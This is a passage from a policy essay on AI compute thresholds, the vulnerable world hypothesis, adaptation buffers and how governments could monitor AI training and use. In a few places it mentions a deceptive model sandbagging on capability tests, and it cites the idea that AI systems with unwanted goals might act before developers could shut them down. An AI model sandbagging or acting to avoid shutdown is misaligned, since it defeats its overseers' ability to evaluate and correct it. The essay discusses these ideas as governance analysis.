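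The journalist Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission can change the threshold by itself, but in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The rules were due to become enforceable that August. Even a threshold of 10²⁶ might cover many models before long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

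### How well compute tracks danger

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds like these will probably fail to reduce risk. She points out that no policy using 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ includes a reason for choosing that number. The relationship between compute and ability also keeps changing. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

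Some of her evidence compares models by size, which exaggerates the problem for compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, so the difference in compute is only about fivefold. A fivefold error would still be enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal limit.

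Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Researchers have found a fairly regular trend for code generation across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities improve erratically. She would replace the fixed number with an index of several risk measures and have regulators examine roughly the top 5% to 10% of models each year. This seems a sensible way to spend a limited audit budget. It wouldn't work as a ban, because it would select the same share of models each year regardless of how dangerous they were.

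Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose as a filter, which can be crude if better tests follow. This is a good defence of the EU's number but not of MIRI's, because a model that the treaty forbids anyone to train can't be tested. The MIRI Technical Governance Team instead argues that compute would track ability more closely under the treaty because the research ban would slow improvements in algorithms and data. The reliability of the compute limit then depends on how well the research ban works.

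### What a low limit costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would mean giving up useful AI abilities, ending the American lead in AI, risking leaking sensitive information to inspectors and imposing costs on industry. People could keep using existing models, and the exceptions for medicine and other uses would reduce the loss of abilities. But a better general-purpose model, useful in many sciences, probably wouldn't get an exception.

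Monitoring would cover quite small projects. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and give written approval for a run of 10²² FLOP, which costs only $10,000 to $25,000. A typical notable model of 2023 already used slightly more compute than that. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports regulating AI through compute but warns that some ways of doing so would centralise control over an increasingly important technology.

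Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that it would be worse for a company to build a controllable superintelligence, because perhaps one to ten people might then be in charge of it. That reply is strong only if superintelligence is likely without a treaty.

Some enforcement tools don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that developing chips that reliably count their own operations would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four years. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips. One reader of MIRI's post thinks superintelligence might take as little as 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the reader argues against any plan that would need one. Enforceability therefore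 constrains the bell-curve method, which can produce limits that inspectors couldn't check.

The best argument for a low limit is that governments can raise it later. If they set it too high, someone may train a dangerous model, and nobody could prove afterwards that every copy was gone. Barnett explains that training a large model already puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A limit that is too low can also do permanent harm, because patients may die for lack of a drug that better AI would have found. The drafters would accept such losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million might reasonably refuse.

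### Testing for the ability itself

Governments could instead ban the dangerous abilities and ignore compute. This would avoid Hooker's objection, but developers can test a model only after they have at least partly trained it, and by then a dangerous model might be impossible to contain. Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly alter the model's answers, and a developer could deliberately make the model do badly, or a deceptive model could do badly on purpose. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that without a compute filter, small companies might also have to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

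Governments can combine the two approaches. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors could ask for intermediate versions of any model in the monitored band and pause the run if they saw worrying abilities. Governments could also raise the ban threshold in small steps and test the new models after each one. For example, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in threefold steps would take five rounds of testing.

This would be safe only if each dangerous ability appeared in a weaker form at least one step earlier and testers noticed it. Break-in replication gave some warning, since Anthropic's Opus models got better at it over three releases. But most of the improvement came between the last two, only three months apart, so a regulator who tested once a year could easily have missed the early signs.

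## What each threshold implies about lasting control

Inspectors can enforce a limit on AI training only while the dangerous training runs are big enough to find. As the runs get smaller, inspections have to become more intrusive, and it isn't obvious when they could ever stop. Several writers have made claims that together support a bleak answer, which is that no settlement on AI can last unless someone enforces it permanently. The argument has four premises:

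1. The cost of a dangerous system keeps falling until many people can pay it.
2. The danger depends on a system's absolute level of ability, even if other people have stronger systems.
3. Defences don't improve enough to cancel the danger.
4. At least one of the many people who can afford the system will build or misuse it.

If all four premises are true of the same kind of system, any agreement that lapses will eventually end in disaster. But the evidence for falling costs is strongest for small replicators, the case for absolute danger is strongest for weapons, and the doubts about defence are greatest for superintelligence. Someone who takes each premise from a different threshold may reach a conclusion that is true of none of them.

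### At least one person in a million

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the last premise its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks that although hardly anyone would want to, any large population includes a few people who would destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion, because of delusions or just to see what happens. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Punishment doesn't deter them, and with bombs that easy to make, a few hundred attackers could wreck civilisation.

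His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at preventing crimes by small groups and getting countries to cooperate. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

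Suppose each group that has a dangerous technology misuses it with probability p, independently of the others. With n groups, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Groups with the technology | If p is one in a million | If p is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 130,000 | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

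The third row is roughly the number of RTX 4090 graphics cards people had bought by January 2023, mostly for gaming PCs, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. The table shows why the number of people who can afford a system matters. If each group has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, misuse is very unlikely with a thousand groups and almost certain with ten million.

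Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people with such motives would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology would take one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers covers 0.3 of an order, which is 5% to 10% of the range.

An apocalyptic motive matters mainly for weapons. A much weaker motive, such as a criminal's wish for free hardware, is enough for releasing a replicator, and ordinary ambition is enough for building a superhuman system or an automated researcher. Bostrom has separate categories for technologies that tempt powerful actors to take terrible risks and for those that do harm nobody intended. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere.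 Their leaders might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Germany would get the bomb first.

AI companies are already trying to automate AI research, so somebody will almost certainly build a system that can do it if it's possible, even if only ten actors could. It's less certain that building it would lead to disaster. Both points also apply to broad superhuman ability, where people who expect developers to lose control of the system don't think disaster would require a malicious user.

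### How far costs can fall

The number of groups able to train advanced models has grown quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, four years after OpenAI released GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues give an older example from image recognition. The cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall, or about 3.8-fold a year.

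However, costs can't fall below the floor, so the argument holds only if many people can afford that minimum. They clearly can for copying and simple break-ins, which take only a single rented chip. Helping novices with known weapons may be nearly as affordable if Anthropic was right to place its small Haiku 5.5 model at that level, although only Anthropic has the model's parameters.

For broad superhuman ability, whether control can last depends largely on how much hardware the system needs to run, which Byrnes has estimated. If one gaming PC is enough, he expects the technology to be abundant and ungovernable without extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance. If it takes a thousand GPUs, governments would have far fewer places to watch. The difficulty of controlling automated research could fall between these two cases if small groups can get the system but can't afford the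 experiments.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious but imperfect precedent for permanent control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation among the things that control has required. It was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept dropping. Governments could at first have tracked large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

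### What a lead is worth

Small groups may one day have dangerous AI, but larger actors will have stronger AI. Many people think this difference in strength is what matters, and that is the main objection to the argument for permanent enforcement.

Better methods bring a dangerous ability within reach of small groups, but they also move the largest developers further ahead. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Suppose a small group can afford 10²³ FLOP, a large developer can afford 10²⁶, and the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold each year. The table converts each budget into the compute that would have given the same result in year 0.

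| Year | Small group | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |

If danger starts at 10²⁷, the developer reaches it in year 1 and the group in year 4, when the developer is still a thousand times ahead. If the developer also increased its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the trend for notable models, it would be about 280,000 times ahead by year 4. The group's new hacking model would face defenders who had already had better models for three years.

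Pilz and colleagues explain why such a lead might be worth less than it looks. On some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling and followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a better model now gains almost nothing. The leader can still run more copies, which may help with defence. Other fields favour the attacker, and even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped design. If the most advanced systems are hard to control, their owners can't rely on them for defence.

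In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that big actors may fail to use their lead to protect the world from careless small ones. They might not manage to coordinate, they might not try, or attack might be inherently easier than defense. He compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or deadly. Plenty of clever people and powerful institutions could work to ban it, but most don't, and a few make the problem worse.

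*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) adds that people may not trust good AI systems enough to let them mount a defence. That leaves options such as forcibly preventing anyone from building human-level AI, relying on friendly AI systems that people can't correct, or building a massive defence system. Each would itself be a kind of permanent enforcement.

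One example of institutional failure doesn't show that leaders will usually waste their advantage. Companies have good commercial reasons to protect their own networks, so they will probably use a lead in hacking ability at least partly for defense. They have much less reason to pay for masks and disease monitoring for everyone else.

Byrnes also questions whether the big actors will be ahead. People do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university group could find a much better algorithm and bring it to human level on its own hardware. There would then be no stronger system to defend against that group's system.

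### When absolute ability matters

For weapons, the case for an absolute threshold depends on how much damage one use can do. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. Most cities would probably survive if the result is one small nuclear device, but if it is a pathogen that can kill billions, he expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years.

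Devastation, as Bostrom defines it, means about 1.2 billion deaths. That would take 1,200 attacks that killed a million people each, or two that killed 600 million each. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, and it would take hundreds of thousands of events of that size to reach Bostrom's level. A company could therefore have reason to lock away a system that isn't dangerous enough to justify permanent controls on everybody.

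Relative strength matters more for replicators. A weak one has to either find badly protected machines while defenders use stronger models to fix them, or earn the money to rent machines while competing with people who run better models. Nobody has shown that a replicator at the level of Qwen3.6-27B could survive under these conditions.

Broad superhuman ability is harder to classify. Byrnes thinks one or a few systems at von Neumann's level could probably arrange a deadly pandemic, which would make the danger absolute, but mainly because the danger of biological weapons is absolute. In a contest for money, territory or political influence, thousands of stronger systems on the other side would matter a lot if their owners could control them. An automated researcher does no direct harm, so whether its danger is absolute depends on the system it builds.

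### Whether defences catch up

Defenders have the best chance against weak replicators, because defenders can fix the flaws, remove intruders and close rented accounts. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that AI systems with unwanted goals may act while they are still weaker than humanity, because their developers could shut them down or delete them if they waited. Failed attempts would do limited damage, and defenders would learn from them what to expect. A self-sustaining population that kept upgrading its own model would be much harder for defenders to handle.

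Biological weapons are the most worrying case. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about plans to invest heavily in protective technology, because such weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. That seems right when comparing the design of a pathogen with the design of its cure, but it is less clearly true of protection as a whole, since a supply of good masks could help against many airborne diseases, natural or engineered.

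There is very little evidence about superhuman systems. Toner applies her case for adaptation only to misuse and is much less hopeful about AI takeover. People have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Automated research could make lasting control harder or easier, because the same system that finds better training methods might also find better ways to secure software or control AI.

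Permanent enforcement also requires the premise that defences are inadequate to hold forever, and nobody can establish that. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes reasonably affordable, and that the vulnerability is permanent only if no protection is possible and the technology isn't lost. Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would likewise end once researchers had good reason to think they could continue without catastrophe, though this might take decades. Their worries support enforcement for as long as defence is inadequate.

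### The time between the first system and cheap copies

Toner calls the time lag between the leading models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. She thinks governments should use this period well, since trying to keep a given ability out of everyone's hands indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive.

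She estimates that AI that needs a world-class cluster will often need just a gaming chip only a couple of years later. This is compatible with the lag of four to eight months for open-weight models, because the largest of them don't fit on a gaming chip. A group with a small cluster may wait only months, while someone with a laptop waits longer.

If every leading developer withheld its model's parameters, a small group would have to train its own model. In the earlier example of 16 H100s, a 10²⁶ FLOP system and tenfold yearly progress, that could lengthen the buffer from four months to about three years, but only if nobody with a comparable model published it or let it leak. Toner supports delays of this kind and also wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities, which would let preparation start earlier.

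The threshold affects the length of the buffer too. Leading developers cross a harder threshold later and with larger training runs, so a small group with a fixed budget is further behind on that day. If the leaders' compute grows 4.1-fold a year, every extra year before they cross adds

log₁₀(4.1) ÷ log₁₀(g) years

to the small group's wait, where g is the yearly efficiency factor. That is 1.3 years at threefold progress and about seven months at tenfold. Broad superhuman ability should therefore have a fairly long buffer if it arrives through ever larger training runs, and none if it arrives through Byrnes's small algorithm. Automated AI research may shorten its own buffer, because it could speed up the algorithmic progress that brings costs down. The buffer for plain copying ended long ago.

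Bernardi and colleagues divide the preparation into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly, defence limits the first harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. In their example of terrorists attacking power grids and other critical systems, avoidance includes detecting intruders early and agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders. Defence includes using AI to find and fix flaws, and remedy includes backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

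To defend against biological weapons, Toner suggests screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert and offers the list only as a sketch.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. This can be very slow, as when societies took decades to act on smoking after most people understood the harm. Four months might be enough to fix many known software flaws, but probably not to equip a country for a new disease, while three years would allow much more adaptation.

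Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. Anthropic now places a small model at that level, so much of the buffer may be gone. However, the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that models from 2025 helped novices much. Toner is also gloomy about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and possible loss of control over AI.

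### Why use is harder to control than training

A large training run takes place in a few buildings, uses a lot of electricity and eventually ends. The finished model can run in many more places, and copies don't wear out. The same 100,000 GPUs that a developer could use to train one model could, in groups of 13, run a terabyte-sized model in about 7,700 separate locations. MIRI's treaty leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and those are large enough to run such a model. Once somebody had trained a dangerous model, governments would need to monitor clusters this small as well.

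Barnett describes two ways inspectors could monitor use. They could try to detect forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Detecting forbidden work requires distinguishing a weapons project from legitimate science, which often involves the same knowledge. Checking for approved models may be simpler to define, but it has to cover every cluster that could run a dangerous model.

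Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because even a developer that destroyed every copy couldn't prove this to a rival country. Somebody might have copied the parameters before surveillance began, and the developer could extract them from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. The authorities might be able to stop the model from spreading if only a few people had a copy, but almost certainly not if thousands had downloaded it.

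Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the development or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. But failures of chip monitoring are reversible, because governments can install better equipment. For a dangerous model that could also replicate on its own, he cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

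A developer can control how a model is used much more easily while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Users can sometimes get around the filters, but the developer can respond when it notices. This control ends if the model's parameters are stolen or publicly released.

### Which policy each threshold favours

If simple replication is the threshold, resilience is the obvious policy. A limit on future training would come too late, and monitoring every chip that could run a small replicator would be out of proportion to the harm the replicator does. Fixing vulnerable machines also helps against human hackers. Cloud companies could also check who rents their chips and shut down models that are causing harm, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. Self-sustaining replication by a much more capable model would justify stronger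 action before its release.

For weapons that a small group can use, resilience is still the first priority, but buying time becomes more important. Developers should withhold the parameters of models that give substantial help, and governments should use the delay to build defences and control the physical materials. Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service, so that people couldn't buy their own machines. A limit on training compute is a poor tool for this threshold, since a small model may be enough and most large ones are for other purposes.

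The case for permanent enforcement is strongest at this threshold if defences never become good enough, and it may mean monitoring people as well as chips. Bostrom describes a device that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones continuously uploading data for computers to analyse. He calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. He mostly sets aside the arguments against such a system, which are serious because whoever ran it would have enormous power over everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues consider government oversight of ever-smaller AI developers impractical and undesirable. Adaptation would have to fail badly before surveillance on Bostrom's scale became the better choice.

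A threshold of broad superhuman ability supports controlling training, because people may not get a chance to adapt after a mistake. It also supports restricting research, because better methods steadily reduce the compute needed, which weakens any limit on it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months. How long control could last depends on the kind of system. If superhuman ability requires huge training runs for decades, inspectors can watch a manageable number of data centres. If it requires only Byrnes's small algorithm, control depends almost entirely on preventing its discovery.

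Automated AI research calls for the earliest intervention, since restrictions on human researchers become much less effective once AI can do their work. Barnett recommends that governments closely follow companies' progress towards automation, with mandatory reports and possibly resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Once such a system exists, governments would also have to monitor the compute used to run models, because copies of an already trained model would be doing the research.

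The scope of that monitoring depends on how many chips the experiments need. If useful research takes thousands of chips, governments can concentrate on large data centres and leave small groups alone. If 16 chips are enough, they would have to find every small cluster running an automated researcher, because a single undetected group could publish a method that made the next dangerous system cheaper for everyone.
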